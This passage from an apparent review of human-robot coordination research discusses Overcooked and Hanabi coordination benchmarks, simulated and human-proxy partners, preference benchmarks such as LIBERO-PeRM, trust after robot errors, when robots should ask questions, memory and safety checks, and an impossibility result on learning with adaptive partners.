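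Self-play agents avoid the penalty for pressing the button by developing private signals, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter, that a stranger can't interpret. The table shows average scores in the simpler layout of each kind, first with the agent's usual training partner or a copy of itself, and then with a stranger. Penalties, such as those for delivering the wrong dish, can make a score negative.

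| Method | Grounded coordination | Test-time protocol | Demo cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 154 → −55 | 145 → −81 | 172 → 36 |
| Self-play with varied starts | 156 → −17 | 161 → −55 | 170 → 112 |
| Other-Play | 122 → 4 | 121 → −3 | 149 → 47 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 64 → 46 | 35 → 6 | 22 → 1 |

Varied starting points still helped in the demo cook layout, where the partner's actions have an obvious meaning, but they helped much less where the players had to agree on a signal. In the larger test-time protocol layout, Fictitious Co-Play had the best average with a stranger, at 23.

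These layouts can test online adaptation to a partner's strategy, which the original game hardly requires. Gessler and colleagues argue that the layouts call for new methods that adapt during play, but they didn't test any method designed to do so, and their results don't show whether one would succeed. The partners in their tests were trained agents, and two agents that cannot adapt have no way to agree on a signal. A person would probably notice after one wrong soup that their signal had failed and try a clearer one, which could make the agent's task easier than in these tests.

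### Simulated partners with habits of their own

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, object that the partners researchers test with often come from the same method as the partners they train with. Their toolkit generates the test partners separately, by giving each one a taste for certain events in the game:

r_w(s, a) = r(s, a) + w·φ(s, a)

Here r is the game's ordinary reward, φ records which events have just happened, and w gives the partner's preference for or against each event. For example, a positive weight on putting onions in pots produces a cook that favours that job. Wang and colleagues limit the size of the weights and the number of events with nonzero weights for each partner, which rules out very strange behaviour. The ordinary reward stays in the formula so that every partner still has an incentive to finish the task. A second agent trains alongside the partner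 on the ordinary reward alone and becomes an approximate best response to it.

A large set of such partners can still be a poor test. A cook who insists on carrying the onions and a cook who refuses to carry dishes behave differently, but a robot that carries the dishes suits both. Wang and colleagues therefore choose test partners whose best responses differ. They describe each best response by a list θ of how often it causes each event, compare every pair with

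K_ij = θ_i · θ_j,

and look for a set of partners for which the determinant of the table K is large. With two responses whose lists have length one, the determinant is 1 − c², where c is their similarity. It is 0 if the responses are identical, 0.64 if c is 0.6, and 1 if they have nothing in common. The final set also includes less-trained versions of the partners, to vary their skill.

The toolkit scores an agent by comparing it with the best response to each partner, which is close to measuring regret. If a clumsy partner can deliver at most three soups with anyone, an agent that delivers three with them has done as well as possible. Delivering three with a partner who could have delivered ten is a failure, but an ordinary average would treat the two results alike.

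Wang and colleagues report that the toolkit's results were consistent with an evaluation in which people played with the agents. This is a good reason to use the toolkit for comparing methods, but the results could agree even if some simulated partners don't behave like people. The toolkit can test both frozen policies and policies that adapt, because a partner's preferences last for the whole game and an agent can use what it learns about them.

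The agent isn't rewarded for satisfying its partner's preferences. If a partner likes putting onions in pots, the agent can take over that job and lose nothing as long as the soup arrives on time. The toolkit's "behaviour preference" therefore works like an unknown strategy in the test. Partners can also care only about events that the designers listed in advance.

### What a human proxy leaves out

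Another way to make test partners more realistic is to copy people, as Carroll and colleagues did with a small set of games. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, used a large set of human games to build proxies for two-player and three-player Hanabi, the card game that Hu and colleagues used to test Other-Play. They published only 3,079 of the games for other researchers to train with, to encourage methods that need little human data. They run the proxies on a controlled system instead of releasing them, so that nobody can train an agent with the partners it will be tested with.

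The challenge is a fair test of how well a prior learned from a modest number of human games carries over to human-like play. It is less suited to studying how a person and a machine adapt to each other, because imitation doesn't fully capture how people adapt.

A proxy can lose the differences between people by averaging over them. Suppose half of all cooks always walk clockwise round the counter and the other half always walk anticlockwise. A proxy that predicts the next action only from the current state of the game, as Carroll and colleagues' proxies did, learns to choose each direction half the time. A real cook who has gone clockwise five times will do so again. The proxy goes clockwise five times in a row in only one game out of 32, and even then it is equally likely to go either way next. Adapting to a partner would help an agent with every person in the data but not with the proxy,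 so testing with the proxy favours policies that ignore the partner's history. Designers can avoid the problem with a proxy that takes the history as input, or with a separate proxy for each style of play.

More recordings of people playing with people won't show how a person responds to a robot. Nobody in them has to deal with a robot that stands in a doorway for ten seconds. A person who did might wait, walk round it, or decide that the robot is useless and do the whole job alone. After a few games, they might learn to leave the doorway to the robot. A proxy trained on these recordings can draw only on what people did with one another in roughly similar situations, and if its weights stay fixed, it will treat the robot in the twentieth game as it did in the first. Proxies for people's corrections have the same problem, since people correct a competent robot differently from a clumsy one.

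Tests with a proxy can underestimate or overestimate how well a robot will work with people. People may compensate for a robot's faults when a proxy would not, or they may lose patience with behaviour that a proxy would tolerate forever. In Carroll and colleagues' experiments, the agent trained with a human model had a smaller lead over self-play agents with people than with the proxy.

Testing with people avoids these problems, but the result depends on which people take part. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) tested two Hanabi agents with strangers of varying skill and compared them with human experts who had each played for more than 500 hours. Overall, both agents scored higher than the experts. The human experts had a clear lead when their partners were also experts, but the agents generally did better with everyone else. The groups were small and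 the margins of error large. Many experts also play mostly with people they know, so a game with strangers may not have shown them at their best. Still, the trend suggests that whether the agents score better or worse than a human expert could depend on how many of the partners are experts.

The players in that study did not know which partners were machines. Everyone had a random username, and the agents paused before moving, with longer pauses when they were less certain. This made the comparison with human experts fairer, but it also removed any effect of knowing that the partner is a machine. People will know that a household robot is a machine, and they may give it less help or patience than they would give a human stranger.

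### When the best score is not what people want

Studies with people, such as the one that tested TALENTS, can capture these reactions, but the score still counts only points in the game. *Learning Preferences without Interaction for Cooperative AI* (NeurIPS 2025) is based on the premise that what people want often differs from what earns the most reward. Its method learns preferences from a small amount of recorded human feedback, without interacting with the people who gave it. Training on so little data can make an agent worse with other partners, so the method alternates between learning the preferences and practising with simulated partners to recover the agent's general ability to cooperate. The paper reports good results across several styles of preference in a benchmark built on Overcooked.

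McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, directly measured the difference between scores and people's wishes. They trained an Overcooked agent whose input includes a weight for each of three jobs: putting onions in the pot, putting soup in a dish, and delivering it. In training, the agent gets extra reward for doing a job with a positive weight and a penalty for doing one with a negative weight. The weights change at random from game to game, so a single network learns many ways to play. A person can then set the weights to get the behaviour they want.

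In the first experiment, the researchers kept the settings hidden and neutral, and 59 participants compared the new agent with an ordinary self-play agent in 45-second rounds. Teams with the new agent delivered significantly more soup in four of the five kitchens, and most people preferred it in the same four. It had no advantage in the fifth kitchen, Forced Coordination, where only one of the two cooks does the jobs that the weights affect.

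The second experiment separated the two. Each of 116 people played with the same kind of agent under three conditions: they could choose its settings, see but not change them, or play without any information about them. They played three rounds in a kitchen under each condition, then picked a partner for a tenth round. They earned a bonus for every dish, so they had a reason to care about the score.

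After adjusting for the number of dishes delivered, people rated the partner they controlled 1.55 points higher for effectiveness and 1.39 points higher for enjoyment than the partner with hidden settings, on a 21-point scale. Each extra dish was associated with 1.23 more points of enjoyment, so control added about as much enjoyment as one more dish. When people could see the settings but not change them, they found the partner more predictable, but not significantly more effective or enjoyable. In every kitchen, people were most likely to choose the partner they could control for the final round.

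Some people also seem to have chosen a way of working over a higher score. In three kitchens, they tended to encourage the agent to do one job and discourage it from doing the other, even though other settings scored as well or better on average. McDonald and Gonzalez interpret this to mean that people wanted a predictable partner. A simpler possible explanation is that many people didn't know which settings scored best after only three short rounds. People rated the agent lower when it didn't follow its settings, and the effect on enjoyment and perceived effectiveness was stronger if they had chosen the settings themselves.

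An agent trained to maximise soup deliveries would have no reason to respect a person's preference for a particular task. If a person likes delivering the dishes but the agent is faster at it, the score is highest when the agent delivers them. A benchmark that counts only soup therefore ranks the agent higher for taking over the task the person wanted.

### Doing the task but ignoring the preference

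Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-PeRM*, built a benchmark that scores the task and the preference separately. A simulated robot arm gets a task, such as putting a mug on a table, and a preference that limits how it may do the task. The benchmark has 37 individual preferences of three types:

- A motion preference concerns the arm's path or speed, such as keeping away from one part of the table.
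- A skill preference changes how the robot carries out a step, such as placing the mug with its handle facing outward.
- A user profile describes the person, and the robot has to choose objects or places accordingly. For someone who likes to protect table surfaces, it should put the mug on a coaster.

There are 312 tasks, including some with no preference, for comparison. Software generated about 40,800 demonstrations by combining prepared movements, and people reviewed them. Fifteen survey participants rated how human the demonstrations looked (9.11 out of 10) and how plausible the preferences were (8.35).

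Each attempt gets a preference label d of 0, ¼, ¾ or 1. The satisfaction score over N attempts is

SA = (1/N) Σₙ Gₙ dₙ,

where Gₙ is 1 if the robot completes the task and 0 if it does not. A robot that avoids the forbidden part of the table but drops the mug therefore gets no credit.

Li and colleagues tested six vision-language-action models, networks that take camera images and written instructions and output the robot's movements. The strongest, π0.5, completed 97.6% of tasks when its instructions included no preference. They then fine-tuned it on demonstrations of the preferences by training a small set of added weights. The table gives percentages, and its last column shows the same tasks and preferences in rooms whose layout was not in the training data.

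| Preference type | Completed before fine-tuning | Satisfaction before | Completed after | Satisfaction after | Satisfaction in unseen layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 97.5 | 24.4 | 90.0 | 85.4 | 43.4 |
| Skill | 100.0 | 25.0 | 78.9 | 76.7 | 26.9 |
| User profile | 19.1 | 19.1 | 86.7 | 85.2 | 20.6 |
| All types | 66.7 | 37.9 | 85.0 | 82.5 | 28.4 |

Before fine-tuning, π0.5 completed almost every task with a motion or skill preference but mostly ignored the preference. Its satisfaction scores may even overstate how well it followed preferences, because both are almost exactly a quarter of the completion rate, as they would be if every successful attempt had received the lowest label above zero. In tasks with user profiles, ignoring the preference usually meant choosing the wrong object or place, so the task failed too.

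Some of the other models had trouble completing tasks when the instructions included a preference. OpenVLA-OFT completed 91.2% of tasks without a preference but only 40.0% with one, and its overall satisfaction score was 4.5%. A benchmark that measured only task completion without preferences would have ranked it above several models that followed preferences better.

Fine-tuning raised satisfaction from 37.9% to 82.5% over all types. The starting figure is puzzling because it is higher than the score for each of the three types, which an average should not be. The scores by type are a safer comparison, and they also show large gains. But after learning the preferences, the robot completed fewer of the tasks with motion and skill preferences.

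The result dropped to 28.4% in unseen layouts mainly because the robot completed only 37.5% of the tasks there, and failed attempts scored zero regardless of the preference. When the robot succeeded, it still followed the preference fairly well, but the average preference label fell from 0.97 in familiar layouts to about 0.76, which added to the drop. The robot would also face an unfamiliar layout in a new person's home.

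Li and colleagues also found that, with the same number of demonstrations, training on five layouts worked better than training on two. Adding demonstrations of the same tasks without a preference also helped, probably because the robot could then tell which movements belonged to the task and which to the preference. A robot that learned ordinary tasks first and preferences afterwards completed only 52.3% of tasks without a preference, compared with 91.0% for a robot that learned both together. However, the robot that learned both together was worse at motion preferences, with satisfaction of 66.1% compared with 85.4% for preference training alone.

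Mixed training also made the robot better at picking up a preference from context. In these tests, the instruction might mention that guests will use the food immediately, implying that the robot should hurry, or that a mug has just come out of the microwave, implying that it should use the handle. Satisfaction was 70.1% with mixed training and 42.6% with preference training alone. This is a small step towards inferring what a person wants, though the clue is still a sentence written for the robot.

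Real people have several preferences at once, and the robot handled combinations of preferences poorly. After learning two preferences separately, it satisfied both together at a rate of 25.0%. After learning one preference alone and both in combination, it had a satisfaction score of zero when it had to follow only the other. When a preference was incompatible with the task, the robot completed the task in 33.3% of attempts, followed the preference in 29.2%, and did neither in 37.5%. Someone at home could resolve such a conflict if the robot asked, but the benchmark doesn't test whether a robot asks at the right time.

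The robot is given all of these preferences in words. Li and colleagues exclude preferences that a robot would have to infer from earlier interactions, preferences that change, and anything the software cannot score automatically. Any fine-tuning on demonstrations happens before the test, and no simulated person corrects the arm as it works, so the benchmark does not test learning during an interaction. It is evidence about priors, specifically about whether a robot can act on a preference it has been told. Online adaptation also depends on that ability, because a robot that inferred the right preference from two corrections would gain little in a new room if it could not place the mug.

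### Unfamiliar homes without their owners

Recent trials by Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, suggest that robots are getting better at working in new rooms. In September 2026, Figure reported that robots running its new model, Helix 2.5, had completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes (Market Business News, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*), or 237 of 420 (爱范儿, *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家*, 2026). The robots picked up toys, folded towels and made beds.

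Figure trained two versions of the model on the same demonstrations of the three tasks, all from other places. One started from random weights, and the other had first trained on Index, the company's large collection of recorded human behaviour. The version without Index completed 9% of trials. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that Figure used one fixed version of the model per task in all 30 homes, gave no credit for partly finished work, and counted a trial as a failure if anyone had to step in for safety. None of the toys, towels or bedding had appeared in the task demonstrations. Still, these are the company's own figures, and Gulf News notes that they have not been independently peer reviewed. Figure itself says that general humanoid robotics is not solved.

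"Zero-shot" in this claim means that the homes and objects were new. It does not refer to new partners, and the robots had already trained on the three tasks. If the result holds up, it is relevant to the weakness that Li and colleagues found in unseen layouts, because broad training on human behaviour seems to have helped the robots act in new rooms.

The test provides no evidence about the owners' preferences. Figure rented the homes for it, according to the Chinese outlet 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, and decided in advance what counted as success. The four corners of a towel had to end up within about an inch of one another. The pillows and the top corners of the duvet had to reach the top third of the bed, with the cover smooth. The rules were the same in every home, so a robot could pass by folding towels in the home of someone who rolls them.

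## Is there time to learn, and what do early mistakes cost?

A robot that folds towels for someone who prefers them rolled can learn to roll them, but only if that person tolerates enough wrongly folded towels first. Whether learning is worthwhile therefore depends on how long the job lasts and how much the person minds the early mistakes. An update like BLR-HAC's takes a tiny fraction of a second to compute, so the limit is the person's time, not computing time.

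### A break-even example

Consider three invented robots that load dishes one at a time. Robot A has a fixed policy, so its chance of misplacing a dish stays at 30%. Robot B starts with almost no knowledge of people but learns, and after k placements its chance of misplacing the next dish is 0.8 × exp(−k/10). Robot C starts with a good prior and learns at the same rate as B, so its chance is 0.3 × exp(−k/10). The table gives the expected total of misplaced dishes for each robot.

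| Dishes placed | Robot A | Robot B | Robot C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.00 | 5.31 | 1.99 |
| 20 | 6.00 | 7.27 | 2.73 |
| 26 | 7.80 | 7.78 | 2.92 |
| 50 | 15.00 | 8.35 | 3.13 |
| 100 | 30.00 | 8.41 | 3.15 |

B becomes more accurate than A at the eleventh placement, but by then it has made 2.3 more errors, and its total errors don't fall below A's until the 26th. Someone who will only ever load twenty dishes with the robot is better off with A. Over a hundred dishes, B makes over twenty fewer errors than A.

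If errors in the first ten placements count double, the crossing moves to the 35th placement, and if they count triple, it moves to the 44th. B fares even worse if the person switches the robot off after five corrections. Its expected error total reaches five after about nine placements, just before it becomes more accurate than A, so this person would often see only B's worst period. C makes about 3.2 errors in total, however long it works.

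C's low total depends on the assumption that its good start doesn't slow its learning. A robot that learns only from corrections gets fewer of them when it makes fewer errors. C gets about 2.0 in its first ten placements, compared with 5.3 for B. A confident prior can also be slow to overturn, like the prior of 0.001 that took four corrections in the earlier worked example. But C could learn about 2.7 times more slowly than B and still make fewer errors in total.

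The example also assumes that the person corrects every error, wants the same thing throughout, and minds every misplaced item equally, whether a plastic mug or a carving knife.

### Do early mistakes damage trust more?

Counting early errors double is a guess about how people react to them, and experiments on trust only partly support it. Robinette and Wagner (2015), in *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, found that trust fell significantly after a robot failed once at guiding people. It is less clear whether an early failure reduces trust more than a later one.

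In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012), people worked with a partly autonomous robot whose reliability dropped at different times. The drops affected trust and how often people switched the robot's level of autonomy. People took control slightly more often when the drop came midway through or late in the run, but the experiment lacked the statistical power to establish a difference.

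In a follow-up, *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) asked about trust at regular intervals during the run. Trust fell sharply after a drop in reliability and recovered slowly, but a questionnaire at the end of the run did not show the loss of trust from early drops. A robot could therefore get a good rating from people who finished a session, even though many people at home would have switched it off halfway through.

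People may remember a robot more favourably if it improves. In *Recency Bias in Task Performance History Affects Perceptions of Robot Competence*, Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues (2024) showed 53 people the same six videos of a robot arm delivering furniture parts. Two deliveries succeeded, two partly succeeded and two failed, and only the order varied. Average trust was 2.59 out of 7 among people who saw the failures last, 3.68 among those who saw them first and 3.65 among those who saw them in the middle. By this measure, late errors lowered trust more than early ones, which favours B over A. But the participants watched every video, whereas someone using a robot at a dishwasher can stop using it at the fifth dish.

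Two other studies bear on whether a robot can recover from a bad start. In *The persistence of first impressions*, 49 people played a geography game with a robot in three sessions, three to ten days apart. Their opinion of its competence settled sooner than their other impressions of it, which is a problem for a robot that still performs poorly in its first session. However, *Judging robot ability* found a positivity bias in how people revised their stated opinions after a strong first impression, based on six experiments in which 2,660 people played a competitive game against a robot. Some people may never forgive a first error, even if the robot later improves.

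How much confidence people lose in a robot also depends on the kind of error. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 326 people to bet $2 either on a robot arm putting a plastic bottle in the bin or on a coin toss. They combined each bet with the person's confidence in it to get a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to 5 (very confident in the robot). The score fell by 3.40 points after people saw the robot fail to grip the bottle and by 2.46 after they saw it freeze. It fell by 0.67 after the robot threw away a stapler instead, and rose by 0.19 after it threw away a reusable thermos.

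A misplaced dish resembles the stapler more than the failed grip, because the arm works properly but carries out the wrong plan. This suggests that errors about preferences may do less damage than clumsiness. The evidence is weak, however, because the difference between types of failure was not significant after correction for multiple tests (q = 0.068, compared with the study's threshold of 0.05). In addition, 42% of those who saw the thermos go in the bin thought the robot had succeeded, though they might have judged it differently if the thermos had been theirs.

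Participants then watched two successes, after which 95% bet on the robot with at least moderate confidence. Those who had first seen a failure with no recovery still scored the robot 0.70 points lower than the rest. The recovery in confidence is encouraging for a robot that makes one mistake, but B makes five in its first ten placements. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) point out in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* that robots can fail repeatedly during an interaction, whereas researchers have widely studied single failures.

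*Most People Don't Trust Automation*, an article about research at the Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab, reports that people keep losing trust in automation that is less than 70% reliable, while more reliable automation can usually keep some of their trust. Robot A is 70% reliable, and B starts at 20% and passes 70% at the eleventh placement. The 70% figure is a rule of thumb about automation in general, so we can't use it to determine how long a particular person will tolerate B.

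These experiments measured ratings, bets and decisions to take control. They did not measure how many corrections a person will make before giving up, which the break-even calculation requires. The evidence does not justify a fixed penalty for early errors, but it gives designers a good reason to make sure the robot makes few errors in the first session.

### Waiting, testing and asking

A robot can choose an action to learn about a person from their response, instead of waiting for corrections, which come only after a mistake. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh et al., 2016), an autonomous car nudges towards another driver's lane to find out how that person drives. PACE, the Overcooked method, also learns to gather information, by walking round a wall to watch its partner.

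At the dishwasher, the robot could test its guess on an unbreakable item first. Suppose, as before, that 80% of people sort by size and 20% by colour, that the rules disagree about every dish, and that one response reveals which rule the person follows. One of the dishes is a crystal glass that will break if it is put on the wrong shelf, and losing it is as bad as 20 ordinary errors. If the robot places the glass first, its expected loss is 0.2 × 20 = 4. If it places a plastic bowl first, its expected loss is only 0.2, because the person's response reveals the rule before the robot places the glass. The test is only useful if the person is watching and would move a misplaced bowl. The test may also look like an ordinary mistake to the person.

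A robot can learn a preference before making any error by asking, but the question interrupts the person. An open question, such as "Where do you keep this?", can also reveal a preference that is missing from the robot's list, unlike a question that offers only the size rule and the colour rule.

### When a question is worth the interruption

A question is worth asking when its answer could change what the robot does and the expected gain exceeds the cost of asking. In symbols, the robot should ask if

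E_y[ maxₐ E(U(a, θ) | y) ] − maxₐ E(U(a, θ)) > c.

a is the robot's plan, θ is the person's preference, U is the reward over the rest of the job, y is the answer and c is the penalty for the interruption. The first term is the robot's expected reward if it hears the answer before choosing a plan. The second is its highest expected reward without asking. If the robot would choose the same plan whatever the answer, the two terms are equal and asking does not increase the expected reward, however uncertain the robot is.

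The table applies the rule to the dishwasher, assuming that the person answers truthfully and that an interruption is half as bad as an error.

| Situation | Expected loss without asking | Ask? |
|---|---|---|
| Both rules put every dish on the same shelf | 0 | No |
| The rules disagree on twenty dishes, and one correction settles the rule | 0.2 | No |
| The rules disagree on twenty dishes, and the robot ignores corrections | 4 | Yes |
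| The crystal glass has to go in first | 4 | Yes |

A robot that learns quickly from corrections has less reason to ask questions, because a wrong guess leads to only one mistake. Questions are most useful when the robot learns slowly, when the first mistake would be serious, or when nobody will be there to correct it. But the robot's estimate of a question's value depends on its prior. If it wrongly believes that 99% of people sort by size, that belief will make it both guess badly and undervalue asking.

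### What questions cost people in practice

*EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that asks people questions while they handle their belongings. The person wears smart glasses that share their view with the robot. When the wearer picks up a cup, for example, a language model considers tasks the robot might later do with it and looks for missing facts, such as who owns the cup or what they drink from it. For each missing fact, the model has to propose two possible answers and explain how each would change the robot's choice. This requirement is a rough version of the first condition for a worthwhile question.

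The system then gives each fact two scores from 0 to 2, one for its relevance to what the person is doing and one for its usefulness for helping them later. It multiplies the two scores and asks about the fact with the highest product, or asks nothing if every product is zero. Unlike the rule above, this score doesn't account for how likely each answer is or how much the question would disrupt the person.

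Eighteen people tried the system in a laboratory furnished as a home. In each of three rounds, they put away five objects and taught the robot about them in a different way: volunteering information, answering questions afterwards, or answering questions as they worked. The robot could ask up to three questions per object. The table gives average burden on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Person volunteers information | Questions afterwards | Questions during the task |
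|---|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |
| Working out what the robot still lacks | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Having to recall how they handled an object | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |

With questions, people no longer had to work out what the robot needed to know, a significant difference whether the questions came during the task or afterwards. When the questions came during the task, people also didn't have to recall what they had done. Overall workload did not differ significantly. Interruption was highest with questions during the task, but the evidence for that is tentative (p = 0.096 across the three conditions).

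Eleven of the 18 participants most preferred being asked questions during the task, five preferred being asked afterwards, and two preferred to volunteer information. One participant would "rather be interrupted a few times on the spot" than worry about having left something out. Another found the many detailed questions disruptive, and a third wanted a way to pause them when busy. These differences suggest that the robot also has to learn how much each person minds being asked questions.

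The participants were 19 to 33 years old, and the objects belonged to the researchers, who asked participants to treat them as their own. The robot didn't use their answers, so the study is evidence about the burden of teaching but doesn't show how many later mistakes fifteen questions would prevent.

*PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) reduces the teaching needed by having the robot watch which tasks people do themselves and which they hand over. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text, rates the demands of each task, such as reaching high, bending or lifting. A simple statistical model then learns which demands make the person want help. For a vague request such as "help me with the laundry", the system generates ten possible tasks. It scores each one by multiplying its relevance to the situation by the chance that the person would want help with it, then asks the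 person about the two highest-scoring tasks.

Aliasghari and Nejat tested the system on videos of someone who wanted help only with reaching high, only with bending, or only with heavy lifting. The robot first saw four activities and eight clear requests. At least one of its top two suggestions was then suitable in 9 of 10 trials for reaching and all 10 for both bending and lifting. When they removed the learned preference, neither suggestion involved the right kind of help in 7 of 10 trials for reaching and 6 of 10 for lifting.

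The suggestions took 56 to 76 seconds on average, and many people would have picked up the sock themselves by then. With less computation, the delay fell to between 20 and 24 seconds, but a suitable suggestion appeared in only 8, 10 and 7 trials. The researchers judged suitability themselves, and plan user studies to find out whether people want the system's help. They have measured PARAssist's benefit in simulated requests, but have not yet measured its burden on users.

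### Remembering what the person has already taught

A robot that keeps nothing it has learned between sessions repeats its most error-prone period each session. Suppose the invented robots load twenty dishes a day for five days. B makes 36.3 errors in total if it starts afresh each day, more than A's 30, but 8.4 if it keeps what it has learned. C makes 13.6 errors without memory and 3.2 with it.

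*CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds this kind of memory to a vision-language-action model whose weights stay fixed. The system stores each user's habits, lasting preferences and pictures of their belongings in a profile, which it gives to a planner with each new request. It drops temporary instructions when the conversation ends. A second program then checks for lasting preferences that the planner failed to record.

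In one test, the researchers told a real robot how they liked their sandwiches, restarted the program and asked only for a sandwich. The planner chose all 24 subtasks correctly, as it did when the request contained the full instructions. After the user changed the preference in another conversation, it chose 20 of 24 correctly. In a packing task with two users, it chose 16 of 16 items correctly from one user's profile, and 16 of 18 when it had stored both profiles. These figures count correct choices, whether or not the arm then carried them out successfully.

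In a simulated test in which the robot had to find a named object in one of four places, memory also cut the median planning time from 28.6 to 7.0 seconds and raised the number of correct choices from 77 of 88 to all 88.

CarryOn is good evidence that a robot can keep and use a stated preference after a restart, so the person doesn't have to teach it again. The tests don't measure how much effort it takes to teach a preference the first time, and the preferences came from conversation. If someone had only moved the mugs, without saying why, the robot would need a way to turn those corrections into a profile entry.

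### When one mistake is too many

Averaging errors over a hundred dishes makes no sense if one error can injure someone. Suppose a question is as bad as half an ordinary error, and a dangerous mistake is as bad as 1,000. The robot should then ask whenever the chance of that mistake exceeds 0.05%, if the answer would prevent it. If it can't ask, it should choose an action that is safe under every plausible preference. It must not act and wait to be corrected, or run a test that exposes the person to the danger.

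Morales, Carter and colleagues note in *Interaction Needs and Opportunities for Failing Robots* that little is known about how people react when a robot damages property or hurts someone. We can't learn this from the trust experiments with bottles and furniture parts, and preventing the injury matters more than whether the person would forgive the robot.

Some safeguards can work even when the robot doesn't know the person's preference. CarryOn checks the next few movements the model proposes before the arm makes them. It predicts where the gripper and the object it carries will be at each step, and measures their distance from everything they should not touch. The arm then makes the movements in order, stopping before the first one predicted to bring either too close. If the first movement is unsafe, the robot pulls the arm back and looks again.

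Wang, Liu and colleagues tested this on 900 simulated episodes with obstacles, using a model already trained on safe demonstrations. The share of episodes with a safety violation fell from 52.6% to 6.1%. On a real robot arm with an obstacle in its way, runs completed without contact rose from 0 of 20 to all 20.

The improvement is large, but the remaining rate would still be far too high around people. With an independent 6.1% risk in each episode, the chance of at least one violation in twenty episodes would be 72%. The benchmark deliberately puts obstacles in the way, so the risk in an ordinary kitchen could be lower. The robot completed only 25.6% of the simulated tasks without a violation, about the same as without the check, so when the check prevented a violation, the task mostly went unfinished.

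A distance check can't detect harm that depends on the person, because the same movement could be harmless for one person and dangerous for another with an allergy. In one demonstration, CarryOn lifted a lid to serve a vegetarian a carrot, found meat instead and declined to serve it because the user's profile included the dietary preference. A robot that gives an allergy a prior probability of zero will calculate that asking about it has no value, so its designers must make it ask before the first meal.

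## What happens when the person adapts or changes their mind?

Nearly all the methods so far assume that the person's preference and strategy stay the same while the robot learns them. In the exceptions, the change came at a set time, regardless of what the robot had done. Newman and colleagues changed the simulated person's preference partway through a test of BLR-HAC, and the partner was replaced during a test of TALENTS. Real people also react to the robot, so its behaviour can change the preference or strategy it is trying to learn. Someone who sees it put the bowls on the left may start handing over the bowls first, or may stop correcting it and decide that the left is fine.

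### A partner who never forgives

In *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) asked whether any learning method can guarantee cooperation with a partner who also adapts. In their opening example, Alice and Bob play the same small game forever. Alice chooses a row, Bob chooses a column, and the table gives Alice's payoff.

| | Bob plays 1 | Bob plays 2 | Bob plays 3 |
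|---|---|---|---|
| Alice plays 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Alice plays 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Alice doesn't know which of two possible Bobs she has met. One plays 1 as long as she does, but switches permanently to 3 if she ever plays 2. The other plays 2 as long as she does, but switches permanently to 3 if she ever plays 1. The right first move can earn her 2 points in every round, while the wrong one leaves her with 1 point per round. She can't find out which Bob she has without making a move. Her best plan is to toss a coin and stick with the result, which earns 1.5 points per round on average, half a point less than if she knew which Bob she had from the start.

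Loftin and Oliehoek call this loss adaptive regret. It compares Alice's long-run average payoff with what the best fixed strategy would have earned from the first round, given how Bob would have reacted to it. External regret, a more common measure, compares Alice's payoff with what she could have earned against the moves Bob actually made. It doesn't capture the loss here, because both of Alice's actions earn 1 once Bob is playing 3.

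### Why longer exploration does not help

Loftin and Oliehoek's main theorem covers only forgiving partners, because few people would permanently abandon a good arrangement over one wrong move. With a forgiving partner, a player who settles permanently on one action gets the same long-run average payoff whatever they did before.

Even this is not enough. The theorem uses a game in which Alice and Bob each pick one of N actions and earn 1 if they pick the same one and 0 otherwise. For any N of at least 3, and for any learning algorithm Alice might use, there is a forgiving Bob with whom her adaptive regret is at least

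½[(N − 2)/N − δ]².

Here δ is a by-product of the proof and can be arbitrarily close to zero. For very small δ, the bound is about 0.06 with 3 actions and 0.32 with 10, and it approaches 0.5 as the number of actions grows. The best possible average is 1, so Alice can lose about a third of it with 10 actions.

In the first case of the proof, Alice explores for a while and then commits to one action. Bob plays at random until she has almost certainly committed. He then picks the action she was least likely to settle on and matches it whenever she has just played it. Otherwise, he keeps playing at random. With ten actions, Alice usually ends up with a match one time in ten, when committing to Bob's chosen action would have produced a match nearly every time.

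Now suppose Alice never stops exploring. Bob works out from her algorithm how long she is likely to stay with her current action, and he plays at random for that long. He would start matching her just afterwards, but she nearly always switches before he does. Longer trials don't help, because Bob waits longer too. The bound also covers algorithms that decide at random whether to commit or keep exploring, by combining the two arguments.

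A partner can also be slow to respond without trying to defeat the learner. In fictitious play, a standard model of learning in games, Bob plays the best response to the average of Alice's past actions. If she has played 1 for a thousand rounds of the first game, he won't switch to 2 until she has played 2 for more than a thousand rounds. A trial of 500 rounds would earn her nothing, even though playing 2 would eventually earn her 2 per round. A person with an old habit may respond to a robot similarly, and the robot would then give up on a good arrangement before the person got used to it.

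The theorem covers a worst case and includes no evidence about people. The game never ends, the losses are long-run averages, and Bob chooses his strategy with full knowledge of Alice's algorithm. For some of Alice's algorithms, no computer could carry out the strategy that the proof gives Bob. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a learning algorithm that a computer can run could succeed with every forgiving partner that a computer can simulate. The theorem means that any guarantee of cooperation from a household robot has to include some assumption about how people adapt.

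### Partners who are used to cooperating

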